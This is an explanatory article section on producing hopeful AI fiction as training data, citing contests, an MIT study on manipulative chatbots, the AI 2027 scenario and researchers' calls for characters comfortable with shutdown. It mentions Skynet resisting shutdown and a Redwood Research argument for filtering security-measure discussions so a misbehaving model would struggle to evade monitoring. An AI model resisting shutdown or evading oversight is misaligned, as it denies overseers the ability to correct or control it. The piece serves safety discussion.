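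### Hopeful stories written for machines

People have long called for more hopeful stories about AI, but usually for human audiences. The Future of Life Institute has sponsored a competition to imagine futures with friendly AI and helped run a scriptwriting contest. Scientific American describes an MIT study in which people who expected a manipulative chatbot tended to get one, because their expectations affected how they talked to it. Stories could therefore influence a model's behaviour through its users as well as through its training data.

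The newer projects produce stories for the models themselves. Transformer quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI catastrophe, as suggesting that developers give an AI "one million stories of AIs behaving well". One organisation received $5,000 to explore an AI fiction publishing house. A group called Hyperstition supplied hundreds of thousands of stories for some of Tice and colleagues' experiments.

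Marks and colleagues see a particular need for characters who are comfortable with being turned off or modified, a trait they say is rare in fiction. The robot in *Terminator 2* that asks Sarah Connor to destroy it is an exception, although a model trained on the whole series would also read a lot about Skynet, which resists being shut down. Marks and colleagues regard Claude's constitution as partly an attempt to create a new kind of AI character.

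The debate has also made some researchers more cautious about their own publications. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that developers should filter discussions of security measures out of training data, so that a misbehaving model would have to work out for itself how to evade them and be more likely to make a mistake that people notice. By this reasoning, a technical paper on monitoring AI could be more dangerous training material than a novel about a robot uprising.
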